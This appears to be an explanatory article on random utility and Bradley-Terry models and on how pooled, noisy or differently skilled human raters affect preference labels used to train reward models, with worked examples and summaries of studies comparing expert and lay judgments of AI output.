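Some experiments omit the two-option menu and compare a menu containing a decoy for a with one containing a decoy for b. These can also refute random utility. Call the decoys c and d. By regularity, a's share when c is present is at most p(a,b). When d is present, a can lose at most the people who now choose d, so its share is at least p(a,b) - P(d,{a,b,d}). Together these give

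P(a,{a,b,c}) - P(a,{a,b,d}) ≤ P(d,{a,b,d}).

Suppose people choose from a menu of a, b and a decoy for one of them. If 55 per cent choose a when the menu includes a's decoy, but 45 per cent choose a and only 2 per cent choose the decoy when it includes b's decoy instead, no random utility model fits their choices.

Researchers dispute how often the attraction effect occurs. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued in *The Limits of Attraction* that it is largely confined to options described by numbers and tends to vanish when people see pictures or taste the products. That year Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce it, only 11 of which gave a reliable effect. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires people to notice that one option dominates another and to have no strong prior preference between the two main options.

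The dispute is about how well random utility works as an approximation. Eleven of the 91 tests found the effect, more than the four or five expected by chance at the 5 per cent level, so it probably exists in some settings. A failure to find the effect doesn't confirm random utility either, because random utility imposes many other conditions.

### A general test with household budgets

Kitamura and Stoye (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, turned McFadden and Richter's condition into a statistical test for consumer spending. Each menu is a budget, meaning all the combinations of goods a household can buy with a given amount of money at that year's prices. The data come from different households each year. The test allows any distribution of tastes among them, but assumes that this distribution stays the same from year to year and that households prefer more to less.

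Suppose the only two goods are food and clothing. Food is cheap and clothing expensive in year 1, and the reverse is true in year 2. On a graph, the two budget lines cross, and the crossing divides each line into a food-heavy and a clothing-heavy part. Kitamura and Stoye call these parts *patches*. Every point in a patch gives the same information about which budgets the household prefers, so the exact position of its purchase within the patch doesn't matter.

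| Purchase in year 1 | Purchase in year 2 | Consistent with one utility function? |
|---|---|---|
| Food-heavy | Food-heavy | yes |
| Food-heavy | Clothing-heavy | yes |
| Clothing-heavy | Clothing-heavy | yes |
| Clothing-heavy | Food-heavy | no |

A household of the last type buys each good mainly when it is expensive. In each year it could have afforded its purchase from the other year and had money left over, so each purchase would have to be better than the other, which is impossible. If the population has only the first three types, the shares of clothing-heavy purchases in year 1 and food-heavy purchases in year 2 add up to at most 1.

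For more budgets, a computer lists every consistent type as a column of a matrix A, with a 1 for each patch the type chooses and a 0 for the others. Let π be the list of observed patch shares. The data fit a random utility model if and only if π = Aν for some list ν of non-negative numbers, which are the population shares of the types. All the combinations Aν form a cone, and the test measures the distance from the data to it:

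J = N × the minimum over ν ≥ 0 of (π - Aν)′ Ω (π - Aν),

where N is the sample size and Ω contains positive weights for the patches. Suppose that 60 per cent of purchases are clothing-heavy in year 1 and 50 per cent are food-heavy in year 2. These add up to 1.1. With equal weights, the nearest point in the cone has shares of 55 and 45 per cent. All four patch shares are then off by 0.05, so the squared distance is 4 × 0.05² = 0.01.

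To judge whether chance could explain the distance, Kitamura and Stoye resample the data around a nearby point that satisfies the model and count how often the simulated distance is at least as large as the observed one. They handle the usual difficulty with boundaries by giving every type a small minimum share, which shrinks the cone slightly and makes the test treat inequalities that almost bind as binding.

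They applied the test to 26,341 observations from the UK Family Expenditure Survey for 1975 to 1999, from households with a car and at least one child. They examined blocks of seven or eight years, with spending divided into three to five kinds of goods. In most blocks the estimated shares did not fit any random utility model exactly, but none of the violations was statistically significant, and the lowest p-value was 0.13. Many of the violations were tiny; in one block, two shares that should add up to at most 1 had an estimated sum of 1.006.

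Some of these tests were very weak. Total spending tended to grow, so later budgets often lay entirely outside earlier ones, and such pairs cannot reveal a contradiction. With three goods, the seven budgets from 1993 to 1999 had only nine patches and three consistent types, so only one pair of budgets can have crossed. That leaves a single inequality to test, like the one for food and clothing. Other blocks had hundreds of thousands of types, and Kitamura and Stoye's simulations suggest that the test has reasonable power when budgets overlap. For three simulated populations that violated random utility on three budgets, the test rejected the model in 20 to 93 per cent of samples with 100 people per budget, and in at least 97 per cent with 1,000.

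Youmbi (2024), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, reaches a different conclusion from the same survey. He reports evidence against random utility and for a broader model, in which a household cannot contradict itself between two budgets but can have cyclic preferences over three or more. The survey therefore doesn't settle whether British households fit a random utility model.

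### Cost, prediction and distance

The largest matrix in the British application had 336,467 columns. Kitamura and Stoye's program builds each type one budget at a time and abandons it as soon as a contradiction appears. Each matrix took up to an hour to compute, and all the results took a few days on a cluster of 32 machines. The method also works for finite menus, including pairs, where it doesn't require the unknown inequalities of the linear ordering polytope. But the number of types still grows very quickly, a problem that Chang, Saito and Zhu's method reduces.

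In a sequel, *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, Kitamura and Stoye (2019) use the same types to predict choices from a budget that nobody has yet faced. They add the new budget to the list, find all population shares that reproduce the observed choices, and calculate the lowest and highest demand these shares allow.

The distance to the cone could also measure how far choices depart from random utility. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, object to using it to measure one person's rationality. The computation is NP-hard, and they doubt it is feasible for a recent experiment with 27 options and 79 pairs. More importantly, anyone whose choices fit a random utility model would count as fully rational, including a politician who tosses a coin to decide whether to speak as a republican or a socialist.

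Their own index treats an option as acceptable if its choice probability is at least some fraction λ of the highest on the menu. For each λ between 0 and 1, they check whether the acceptable options on all menus could be the best ones under a single preference relation, which may leave some options unranked. The index depends on how many values of λ pass this check. Among the 26 participants in Tversky's and Regenwetter and colleagues' experiments, they also found four who violated weak stochastic transitivity but were consistent with random utility.

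The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose someone ranks three options a, b, c half the time and c, b, a the other half. Every pairwise probability is again one half, but from the full menu they choose a and c half the time each and never b. The distance from random utility is zero. On Ok and Tserenjigmid's index, b is acceptable in both of its pairs but unacceptable on the full menu for every λ, so the choices get the lowest possible rating. They intend the index only for one person's choices, and it would be misleading for pooled data, where two consistent groups could produce the same frequencies.

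## What happens when raters with different values are pooled?

Most preference datasets combine labels from many people, who may want different things. If each rater is consistent and receives comparisons at random, the pooled labels satisfy every condition of a random utility model, apart from sampling error, however much the raters disagree. Pooling usually breaks the conditions for Bradley-Terry, but not always, so labels can fit Bradley-Terry perfectly even when the raters share no utility function.

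### What averaging preserves

Suppose rater k supplies the same share w(k) of the labels for every menu, and chooses a from menu M with probability Pₖ(a, M). The pooled choice probability is

P(a, M) = Σ w(k) Pₖ(a, M), summed over all raters k.

If each rater follows a random utility model, each has a fixed distribution over rankings. Picking rater k with probability w(k) and then drawing a ranking from that rater's distribution defines a single distribution over rankings. Under this distribution, the probability that a is the best option in M is the sum above. A mixture of random utility models is therefore a random utility model.

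If the triangle inequality and the Block-Marschak conditions hold for every rater, they also hold for the average, because they only add and subtract choice probabilities. Averaging need not preserve the product rule, which multiplies probabilities, or strong stochastic transitivity, which depends on the larger of two probabilities.

For example, suppose raters make no mistakes, and 60 per cent of them rank three responses in the order a, b, c, while the other 40 per cent rank them in the order b, c, a.

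| | p(a,b) | p(b,c) | p(a,c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who rank a, b, c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raters who rank b, c, a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pooled labels | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Strong transitivity requires p(a,c) to be at least 1, but it is only 0.6. No other Fechnerian model fits either. Since a beats b exactly as often as it beats c, b and c would need the same score, and then b would beat c only half the time. The models fail because 0.6 is the share of raters who prefer a, whereas a Fechnerian model uses it to measure how much better a is.

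The failure also occurs when each group's choice probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. If each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model, with a gap of 3 between neighbouring scores in its ranking, the pooled probabilities are p(a,b) = 0.57, p(b,c) = 0.95 and p(a,c) = 0.62. A single Bradley-Terry model that matched the first two would give p(a,c) = 0.96.

Two groups with fixed rankings and unequal sizes can't produce a majority cycle, because every majority follows the larger group. Three groups can, as the earlier example with equal groups showed. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) gives the same example. Birnbaum and Gutierrez also had hundreds of people choose among Tversky's gambles, and found that very few repeated an intransitive pattern. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that each rater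 is consistent, at least for simple gambles.

### Disagreement that looks like a shared utility

Disagreement may also be undetectable in the pooled labels. For example, 60 raters might each have one fixed ranking of a, b and c and always answer according to it.

| Ranking, best first | Number of raters |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 20 |
| a, c, b | 10 |
| b, a, c | 15 |
| b, c, a | 5 |
| c, a, b | 6 |
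| c, b, a | 4 |

Of these 60 raters, 36 prefer a to b, 40 prefer b to c, and 45 prefer a to c. The pooled probabilities are therefore 3/5, 2/3 and 3/4, exactly what the Bradley-Terry model gives if a, b and c have weights of 3, 2 and 1. The disagreement is also hidden when raters choose from all three options. Then 30 choose a, 20 choose b and 10 choose c, as Luce's formula predicts for the same weights.

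The numbers in the table come from the *Plackett-Luce model*, which builds a ranking from the top down. It picks the top option with probability proportional to its weight, then picks each next option the same way from those that remain. The ranking a, b, c therefore has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, or 20 raters in 60.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) use a construction that shows why the match is exact for any weights. Each option x gets a random waiting time from an exponential distribution with rate λ(x), and the options are ranked in order of arrival. Because exponential waiting times are memoryless, each remaining option x is the next to arrive with probability proportional to λ(x), which is the Plackett-Luce rule. This is equivalent to the earlier Gumbel model. Minus the logarithm of the waiting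 time equals log λ(x) plus Gumbel noise, so pairwise choices follow Bradley-Terry with u = log λ. The only difference is that each draw of the noise is now interpreted as belonging to a different person and staying fixed for that person.

A good fit is therefore no proof of a shared utility. A quarter of the 60 raters always prefer c to a, and another label from any of them would not change that. What would distinguish them from noisy raters with shared scores is a record of who answered what. If a rater with scores log 3, log 2 and 0 compared all three pairs and erred independently each time, the answers would form a cycle with probability

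3/5 × 2/3 × 1/4 + 2/5 × 1/3 × 3/4 = 0.2.

None of the 60 raters gives cyclic answers. Pooled labels hide this difference. A good fit also doesn't show that the raters are consistent, because inconsistencies can cancel out, as Caliari and Petri proved.

### Who labels which pair

The proof for random utility requires each rater's share w(k) to be the same for every menu. Assigning raters to comparisons at random achieves this, apart from sampling error. Economists usually assume something similar. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, postulate that people have their tastes before they are assigned options, so the distribution of unobserved tastes cannot depend on the options.

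Without this condition, even the triangle inequality can fail. Suppose three groups have the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b. The first group labels only a against b, the second only b against c, and the third only c against a. Every rater is consistent and labels honestly, but p(a,b) = p(b,c) = p(c,a) = 1. These probabilities add up to 3, while in any random utility model their sum is at most 2.

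Much weaker sorting also breaks the inequality. Suppose a share s of the labels on each pair comes from the group named above for that pair, and the rest comes from all three groups equally. Each of the three probabilities is then s + (1 - s) × 2/3, and they add up to 2 + s. The limit is 2, which the three equal groups already reach without sorting, so any positive s exceeds it.

Such sorting could happen if a developer hires new raters before adding response c to the comparisons, or if raters skip pairs they find hard. Sending different prompts to different groups does not violate the inequality, which applies only to comparisons between responses to the same prompt. But a reward model fitted to all the prompts would then learn different people's values from different prompts.

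If the assignment of raters to pairs can depend arbitrarily on the pair, and the pool includes people on both sides of every comparison, consistent raters can produce any pairwise frequencies. A violation of the triangle inequality in pooled labels is therefore evidence of inconsistent raters only if the assignment was random. If the data include each rater's group, and every group has labelled every pair, an analyst can correct for non-random assignment by estimating each group's probabilities separately and averaging them with the same weights for every pair.

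### Mixed logit

Econometricians have a standard model for populations with differing tastes. In *mixed logit*, each person chooses according to Luce's formula, but people differ in how much they value the options' attributes:

P(i, M) = ∫ [ exp(β·xᵢ) / Σ exp(β·xⱼ) ] dG(β), where the sum runs over all j in M.

Here xᵢ lists the attributes of option i (such as a response's length and politeness), β lists the weights one person puts on them, and G is the distribution of β in the population. When β takes only finitely many values, economists call the model a *latent class model*. The two noisy groups above form one with two classes.

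McFadden and Train proved that for almost any random utility model and any positive margin of error, some mixed logit model gives choice probabilities within that margin of the original model's on every menu. The result holds when utility is a bounded, continuous function of the options' attributes and people's characteristics, these attributes and characteristics vary over bounded ranges, menus have a limited number of distinguishable options, and ties have probability zero.

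The proof first approximates each person's utility by a polynomial in the attributes, with coefficients that vary from person to person, and then adds a little Gumbel noise. Given the coefficients, choices follow Luce's formula. Because ties have probability zero, sufficiently small noise rarely changes anyone's choice. Shrinking the noise is equivalent to scaling up the scores. In the two-group example, raising the gap between neighbouring scores from 3 to 10 changes the pooled probabilities from 0.57, 0.95 and 0.62 to 0.60, 1.00 and 0.60, which match those of the error-free raters to two decimal places.

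The theorem does not specify how many polynomial terms or classes an analyst needs, although McFadden and Train cite simulations in which a few classes captured quite complex patterns. They also warn that the estimates can grow without limit if the model is exactly right before the noise is added. With labels from the two error-free groups, for example, a larger gap always fits better, so there is no best finite estimate. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) adds that the model's flexibility makes it hard to identify and estimate.

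Many applications use only a few attributes and no polynomial terms, which makes their models much less flexible. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2022) studies such models on a fixed, finite set of options, allowing each option a constant that is the same for everyone. It shows that they can approximate every mixture of rankings if and only if the options' attribute vectors are *affinely independent*, meaning that no vector is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to one. Except in special cases, this holds whenever the number of attributes is at least the number of options minus one.

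With too few attributes, the model can fail to represent some disagreements between people. Suppose a short, a medium and a long response are equally spaced in length, and length is the only attribute. The medium response's score then equals the average of the other two plus a constant h, which is the same for everyone, whatever weight they put on length. If h is positive, nobody can score the medium response lowest, and if h is negative, nobody can score it highest. The model therefore cannot represent a population in which some people like the medium response best and others like it least. Adding squared length as a second attribute solves the problem.

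In sales data for four DVDs with two attributes, Chang and colleagues found that mixed logit without polynomial terms could not closely approximate half of the 24 possible rankings. They worry that a shop that has to drop a product could drop the wrong one, because the model may fail to predict which customers will switch to another product and which will leave.

### How likely are majority cycles?

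Giving each response a single score can match the majority preference on every pair only if those preferences do not form a cycle, such as a majority preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Liu and colleagues conclude that cycles are almost certain when the number of responses is large.

In their model, m raters independently draw rankings of n responses. If all rankings are equally likely, the probability of at least one majority cycle is at least

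1 - c₁ exp(-c₂ n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on m. The proof divides the responses into separate triples. With three raters, each triple forms a cycle with probability 1/18, independently of the others, so the probability that no triple does is (17/18)^(n/3) when n is a multiple of 3. The resulting lower bound is 6 per cent for 3 responses, 44 per cent for 30 and 99.7 per cent for 300.

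Equally likely rankings are unrealistic, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to Plackett-Luce rankings whose weights all lie between two positive numbers A and B. The bound has the same form, but its constants depend on A, B and the number of raters, m. In the proof, a triple forms a cycle with probability at least (A²/6B²)^m when m is 3 or at least 5. This minimum shrinks exponentially as raters are added. With five raters and weights that differ by at most a factor of two, the minimum is about 1 in 8 million, and the bound reaches 63 per cent only at about 24 million responses. The true probability of a cycle may be much higher, since the proof ignores most triples.

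The number of responses must therefore grow while the number of raters stays fixed. This condition matters because the population has no majority cycle in either model. When all rankings are equally likely, every pair of responses is tied. Under Plackett-Luce, the population fits Bradley-Terry exactly, so a majority prefers the response with the higher weight in each pair. The cycles arise only because a finite panel differs by chance from the population.

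For weights of 3, 2 and 1, a panel of three random raters has a majority cycle with probability 1/30. For a panel of 1,000, the probability is below one in 100 million, because a cycle would require at least one majority to contradict the weights. Adding raters does not remove cycles when three responses have equal weights, and the probability of a cycle then approaches about 9 per cent. Nearly equal weights also become common when many responses share a limited range, but a cycle among nearly equal responses does little harm.

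Liu and colleagues defend their choice by noting that the number of raters is finite while a language model can generate unlimited responses. They acknowledge that raters usually rank only a few responses in practice, and they leave open what happens when both numbers grow. The result is therefore weak evidence that a large population's preferences are cyclic. They address that question more directly by calculating that about 6 per cent of populations have a majority cycle if every combination of shares for the six rankings of three responses is equally likely.

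Real opinions are correlated, and depending on how, this can make cycles impossible or certain. Liu and colleagues allow for some correlation by letting a minority of raters have any rankings, even coordinated ones, as long as these are independent of the majority's. The probability that one response beats all the others still tends to zero as responses are added. If no response does and there are no ties, there must be a cycle. But the result requires more than half of the raters to draw their rankings independently from the same Plackett-Luce model.

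If more than half of the raters share one ranking, every majority follows it and no cycle is possible. Cycles are also impossible when the number of raters is odd and their opinions are *single-peaked*. Suppose each rater has an ideal response length and likes responses less the further they are from it. Of a short, a medium and a long response, nobody ranks the medium one last. If a majority prefers short to medium, its members must also prefer medium to long, so short beats long. The same argument applies to a majority that prefers long to medium, which rules out a cycle in either direction. By contrast, with three equal blocs whose rankings are rotations of one another, each majority in the cycle includes two-thirds of the population, and a larger panel makes the cycle more likely to appear.

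## How do differences in expertise differ from differences in values?

Raters who all want the same thing can still disagree, because some are better judges than others. Suppose a prompt asks for the boiling point of ethanol, and every rater wants the correct figure. A chemist will nearly always choose the right response, while someone who knows no chemistry may have to guess. Their labels can differ even though they share a utility function, so this is the most favourable case for the single-latent-utility assumption.

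### One utility, unequal reliability

We can describe such raters by giving each rater i a reliability kᵢ, which is zero or positive:

Pr( rater i prefers a to b ) = s( kᵢ (u(a) - u(b)) ), where s is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula.

A rater with k = 0 guesses, and a rater with a very large k almost always chooses the better response. As we saw with the product rule, pooling raters with different values of k preserves the order of the responses and strong stochastic transitivity, but not the logistic curve. This holds if every pair goes to the same mix of raters and some of them do better than guessing.

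Suppose half the raters have k = 1 and the other half guess. Response a scores 2 more than b, and b scores 2 more than c.

| Pair | Score difference | Raters with k = 1 | Guessers | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 2 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.690 |
| b over c | 2 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.690 |
| a over c | 4 | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.741 |

The pooled odds of a over b and of b over c are both 2.23. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of a over c would be the product of these, 4.97, so p(a,c) would be 0.833, but the pooled value is 0.741. The guessers choose the worse response half the time however bad it is, so the pooled probability of choosing the better response cannot exceed 0.75. If each pair has equally many labels, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model ranks the responses correctly but places neighbouring ones only 0.63 apart in utility.

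Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several responses needs only to rank them correctly, since any increasing transformation of the scores picks the same response. They also show that rater ability, k, and the variety of the responses always affect label accuracy jointly. If the score difference between two random responses is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the share of correct labels depends only on k × σ. It is about 67 per cent when k × σ is 1 and 78 per cent when it is 2. A developer can therefore improve the labels by finding better raters or by comparing responses that differ more.

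Like the results for pooled values, the result for strong transitivity depends on random assignment. If the guessers label only a against c and the other raters label the other two pairs, then p(a,b) = p(b,c) = 0.881 and p(a,c) = 0.5. The triangle sum is 1.26, so no random utility model fits, even though all the raters share one utility function. With random assignment, a clear violation of strong transitivity rules out unequal reliability as the only source of disagreement. Data that satisfy strong transitivity can still come from raters with different values, as they did for the 60 raters with fixed, conflicting rankings.

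### Labels as noisy votes on a fact

If one response really is better, each label is a vote on a question with a right answer. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed such votes in 1785. If each rater is right 60 per cent of the time and errs independently of the others, a majority of 11 raters is right 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98 per cent. When raters differ in values, a larger panel only gives a more precise estimate of how many people hold each view.

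If raters differ in expertise, the more reliable ones should count for more. A label from a rater who is right with probability q changes the log-odds that a response is better by log(q/(1 - q)). This is 2.20 for a rater who is right 90 per cent of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60 per cent of the time, so one 90 per cent rater should outweigh five 60 per cent raters but not six. If raters want different things, there is no accuracy to base such weights on.

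Labels of hate speech in TikTok comments fit the voting picture quite well. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels, and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88 per cent of them. Agreement was 96 per cent where the crowd was unanimous and 72 per cent where it was split. We would expect this if the expert and the crowd were judging the same thing and some comments were harder to judge, but it could also happen if the expert and most of the crowd shared the same values.

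### Estimating reliability from agreement

A developer rarely knows in advance how accurate each rater is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate individual error rates without knowing any of the true answers. Their application was medical records, where a patient's "true" response may be unavailable. The documentation of Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a program for crowdsourced labels, describes the two steps that the method alternates between:

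1. Estimate the probability of each possible true answer, using the raters' labels and the current estimates of their error rates.
2. Re-estimate each rater's error rates, using those probabilities.

A simple case shows why agreement contains enough information. Suppose three raters judge whether claims are true, and each is equally accurate on true and false claims. If raters i and j are right with probabilities qᵢ and qⱼ and err independently, they agree with probability

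A = qᵢ qⱼ + (1 - qᵢ)(1 - qⱼ), which gives 2A - 1 = (2qᵢ - 1)(2qⱼ - 1).

Suppose the first and second raters agree on 74 per cent of claims, the first and third on 58 per cent, and the second and third on 56 per cent. The three values of 2A - 1 are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2q₁ - 1)² = 0.64, so the first rater is right either 90 or 10 per cent of the time. In the first case the other two raters are right 80 and 60 per cent of the time, and in the second case 20 and 40 per cent. Both solutions fit the labels equally well, so the analyst has to choose between them by assuming that most raters are better than chance.

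Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, applied the same idea to comparisons. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives rater k a probability ηₖ of agreeing with the true preference on a pair:

Pr( rater k prefers a to b ) = ηₖ s(u(a) - u(b)) + (1 - ηₖ) s(u(b) - u(a)).

With η = 1, Crowd-BT is ordinary Bradley-Terry. With η = 0.5, the probability is always one half, so the rater's labels have no effect on the scores. With η = 0, the model treats each label as evidence for the opposite choice, which Chen and colleagues intend for "malicious or poorly informed" raters. In Crowd-BT, a careless rater with η = 0.9 still errs 10 per cent of the time when one response is vastly better, whereas in the model with kᵢ, the error rate of any rater with a positive k approaches zero as the score difference grows.

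Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 12,728 comparisons in which 624 people judged which of two documents was harder to read. Crowd-BT put 69.8 per cent of document pairs in the correct order, compared with 68.6 per cent for a version of the kᵢ model and 68.2 per cent for Bradley-Terry. The gain was small, but the raters were already fairly accurate. In a simulation whose raters were right two-thirds of the time on average, Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 80.0 to 86.9 per cent.

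When the simulated raters were right only a third of the time on average, Crowd-BT's accuracy fell to 10.9 per cent because its calculation started from the assumption that every rater was perfect. Accuracy rose to 89.7 per cent when the calculation started from each rater's accuracy on five pairs with known answers. A few known answers matter so much because, in the formula, reversing all the scores and replacing every η by 1 - η leaves every choice probability unchanged.

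Such methods remain in use. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares Crowd-BT with several models that give each rater a noise level, so that raters with noisier labels have less influence.

### When the informed raters are a minority

These methods treat agreement as a sign of competence, which is reasonable only if raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose a specialist is right about 90 per cent of claims, while two lay raters share misconceptions, always agree with each other, and are right 60 per cent of the time. If the specialist's errors are unrelated to theirs, the specialist agrees with each of them on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58 per cent of claims. The value of 2A - 1 is 1 for the lay pair and 0.16 for the specialist with either of them. The calculation above then gives an estimated accuracy of 100 per cent for each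 lay rater and 58 per cent for the specialist.

Crowd-BT can count a minority's labels as evidence against the responses the minority prefers. Suppose 80 per cent of raters always prefer a fluent wrong answer, and the other 20 per cent are specialists who always prefer a clumsy correct one. Starting from the assumption that every rater is reliable, the model assigns the majority a reliability η near 1 and the specialists an η near 0. It then reverses the specialists' labels and counts them as further evidence for the wrong answer. The same would happen to a minority of raters who simply prefer short responses.

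Known answers can correct this when raters disagree about facts, but there are no such answers when they differ in values. Chen and colleagues also suggest constructing known answers from the data, by accepting any pair on which at least 90 per cent of more than ten raters agree, but this again relies on the assumption that the majority is right.

Expertise that varies by subject causes a further problem. A doctor may judge medical answers well and legal answers badly, so a single reliability figure depends on which prompts the doctor happened to label. A model with a separate reliability for each subject solves this if everyone is at least as good as a guesser in every subject. But expertise can also vary between the qualities of a single response. Let the score difference between two responses be the sum of a difference in accuracy and a difference in fluency, and let raters detect the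 two to different degrees:

Pr( rater i prefers a to b ) = s( kᵢ × accuracy difference + mᵢ × fluency difference ).

Suppose a correct response is 3 points better in accuracy and 1 point worse in fluency than a wrong one. Specialists detect both differences fully (k = m = 1), so they see a net advantage of 2 points and choose the correct response 88 per cent of the time. Lay raters detect only the difference in fluency (k = 0, m = 1) and choose the correct response 27 per cent of the time. If specialists supply a tenth of the labels, the correct response gets only 33 per cent of the pooled labels. Collecting more labels from the same mix of people would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

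All of these raters might want the correct answer if they knew which one it was. But a mixed logit model has the same formula, with k and m as the weights people place on accuracy and fluency. Lay raters who cannot see the error therefore produce the same labels as people who see it and don't mind. Whether the two groups differ in expertise or in values, a single latent utility does not describe their labels, because they usually choose different responses.

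### Noise scale and utility scale

Even without bias, choices do not show whether a rater is noisy or sees little difference between the options. A rater with a score difference of 2 and k = 1 chooses the better response 88 per cent of the time, and so does a rater with a score difference of 1 and k = 2. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, warned marketing researchers about this problem in multinomial logit models, where the scale of the estimated utilities is inversely related to the variance of the error. Two groups of consumers with identical tastes can therefore have different estimated coefficients because one group chooses more randomly.

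If all raters share the same scores, we can estimate their relative reliability from the data. Doubling every rater's reliability k and halving every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but it also preserves the ratio between any two raters' values of k. If the scores can also differ between raters, the data determine only the product of k and the score difference for each rater, and many combinations of the two give the same product.

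Comparing raters' coefficients on several attributes helps a little in separating expertise from values. Suppose one rater's coefficients are 2 for accuracy and 1 for politeness, and another's are 1 and 0.5. The second rater may have the same tastes and twice as much noise. A third rater with coefficients of 1 and 2 weighs the attributes differently, which a single noise level cannot explain. But the third rater may value accuracy highly and have trouble recognising it.

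Economists disagree about how much such patterns reveal when nothing is known about the individuals. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* takes up the argument that many apparent differences in taste arise because some consumers choose more randomly than others, and fits models with both kinds of variation to ten data sets. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accept that people differ in how noisy their choices are but reject attempts to separate noise from taste in this way. A mixed logit model with correlated coefficients already includes people whose coefficients are all larger or smaller together, so letting the noise level vary randomly across people may improve the fit only because it makes the combined distribution more flexible.

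Their objection doesn't apply to models that link noise to measured characteristics of the person or the choice, although Hess and Rose warn that unmodelled differences in taste can still distort the result. Models that use additional measurements, which for raters could include training or accuracy on questions with known answers, may also succeed. Self-reported expertise may help little. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), where people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several, crowdworkers who described themselves as English-language experts were right 68.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.0 per cent for other crowdworkers and 80.8 per cent for local students.

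### Experts and lay raters on AI output

If two groups share the same scores and differ only in how noisy their choices are (k), both must favour the same response in every pair, though the noisier group will be closer to an even split. Some results from recent comparisons of expert and lay raters fit this pattern, and others don't.

*What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares ratings of emotional support from language models on three qualities it calls Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. The table shows agreement on closely related scales, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce.

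| Quality | Between two experts | Between two lay raters | Between the lay average and the expert average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

Individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another, yet their average ratings agreed moderately well with the experts' average ratings. This suggests that much of the lay disagreement was noise, which averaging reduces. The expert figures come from only two people and 60 responses. The two experts agreed much less about Endorse than about the other qualities. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that disagreement among experts in subjective evaluation isn't always error.

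In literary writing, experts and lay readers had opposite preferences. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked trained writers and language models to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Without knowing which was which, 28 readers from graduate writing programmes (Master of Fine Arts, or MFA) and 516 other college-educated readers compared human and AI excerpts, making 10,920 judgments in total. The AI excerpts came either from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and examples, or from a version of ChatGPT trained further on the imitated author's complete works.

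| Comparison with human writing | MFA-trained readers who chose the AI excerpt | Other readers who chose the AI excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted AI, faithfulness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Further-trained AI, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Further-trained AI, faithfulness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The percentages for prompted AI follow from the paper's odds ratios, which for writing quality were 0.13 for the MFA-trained readers and 1.82 for the general readers. These ratios divide the AI excerpt's odds of winning by the human excerpt's odds, so they look more extreme than the percentages. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the general readers had a distinct preference and were not just noisy.

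But these are averages over many pairs, and the rule that noise cannot reverse a preference applies to one pair at a time. Readers with shared scores could produce the same averages if the human excerpt was slightly better in most pairs and the AI excerpt far better in a few, because noisy readers would respond mainly to the large differences. A simpler explanation is that the groups noticed or liked different things. The more confidently a detection program classified a prompted excerpt as AI-written, the less likely MFA-trained readers were to choose it, and clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of that effect. The other readers showed no such aversion. They may have missed the clichés, which would be a difference in expertise, or enjoyed the prose anyway, which would be a difference in taste.

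In medicine, experts more clearly know something that lay raters don't. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The physicians rated ChatGPT-5 highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm, while the lay raters gave all three models similarly favourable ratings. Lay people tended to find ChatGPT-5's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. For Gemini, lay trust rose with the physicians' accuracy ratings.

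The two groups rated different qualities, so the study doesn't show that lay people would choose a wrong answer over a correct one. A patient who finds an answer hard to follow isn't contradicting a physician who calls it accurate. The result for ChatGPT-5 does show how a preference for clear answers could work against accurate ones, and the lay raters' failure to distinguish the models looks like low reliability.

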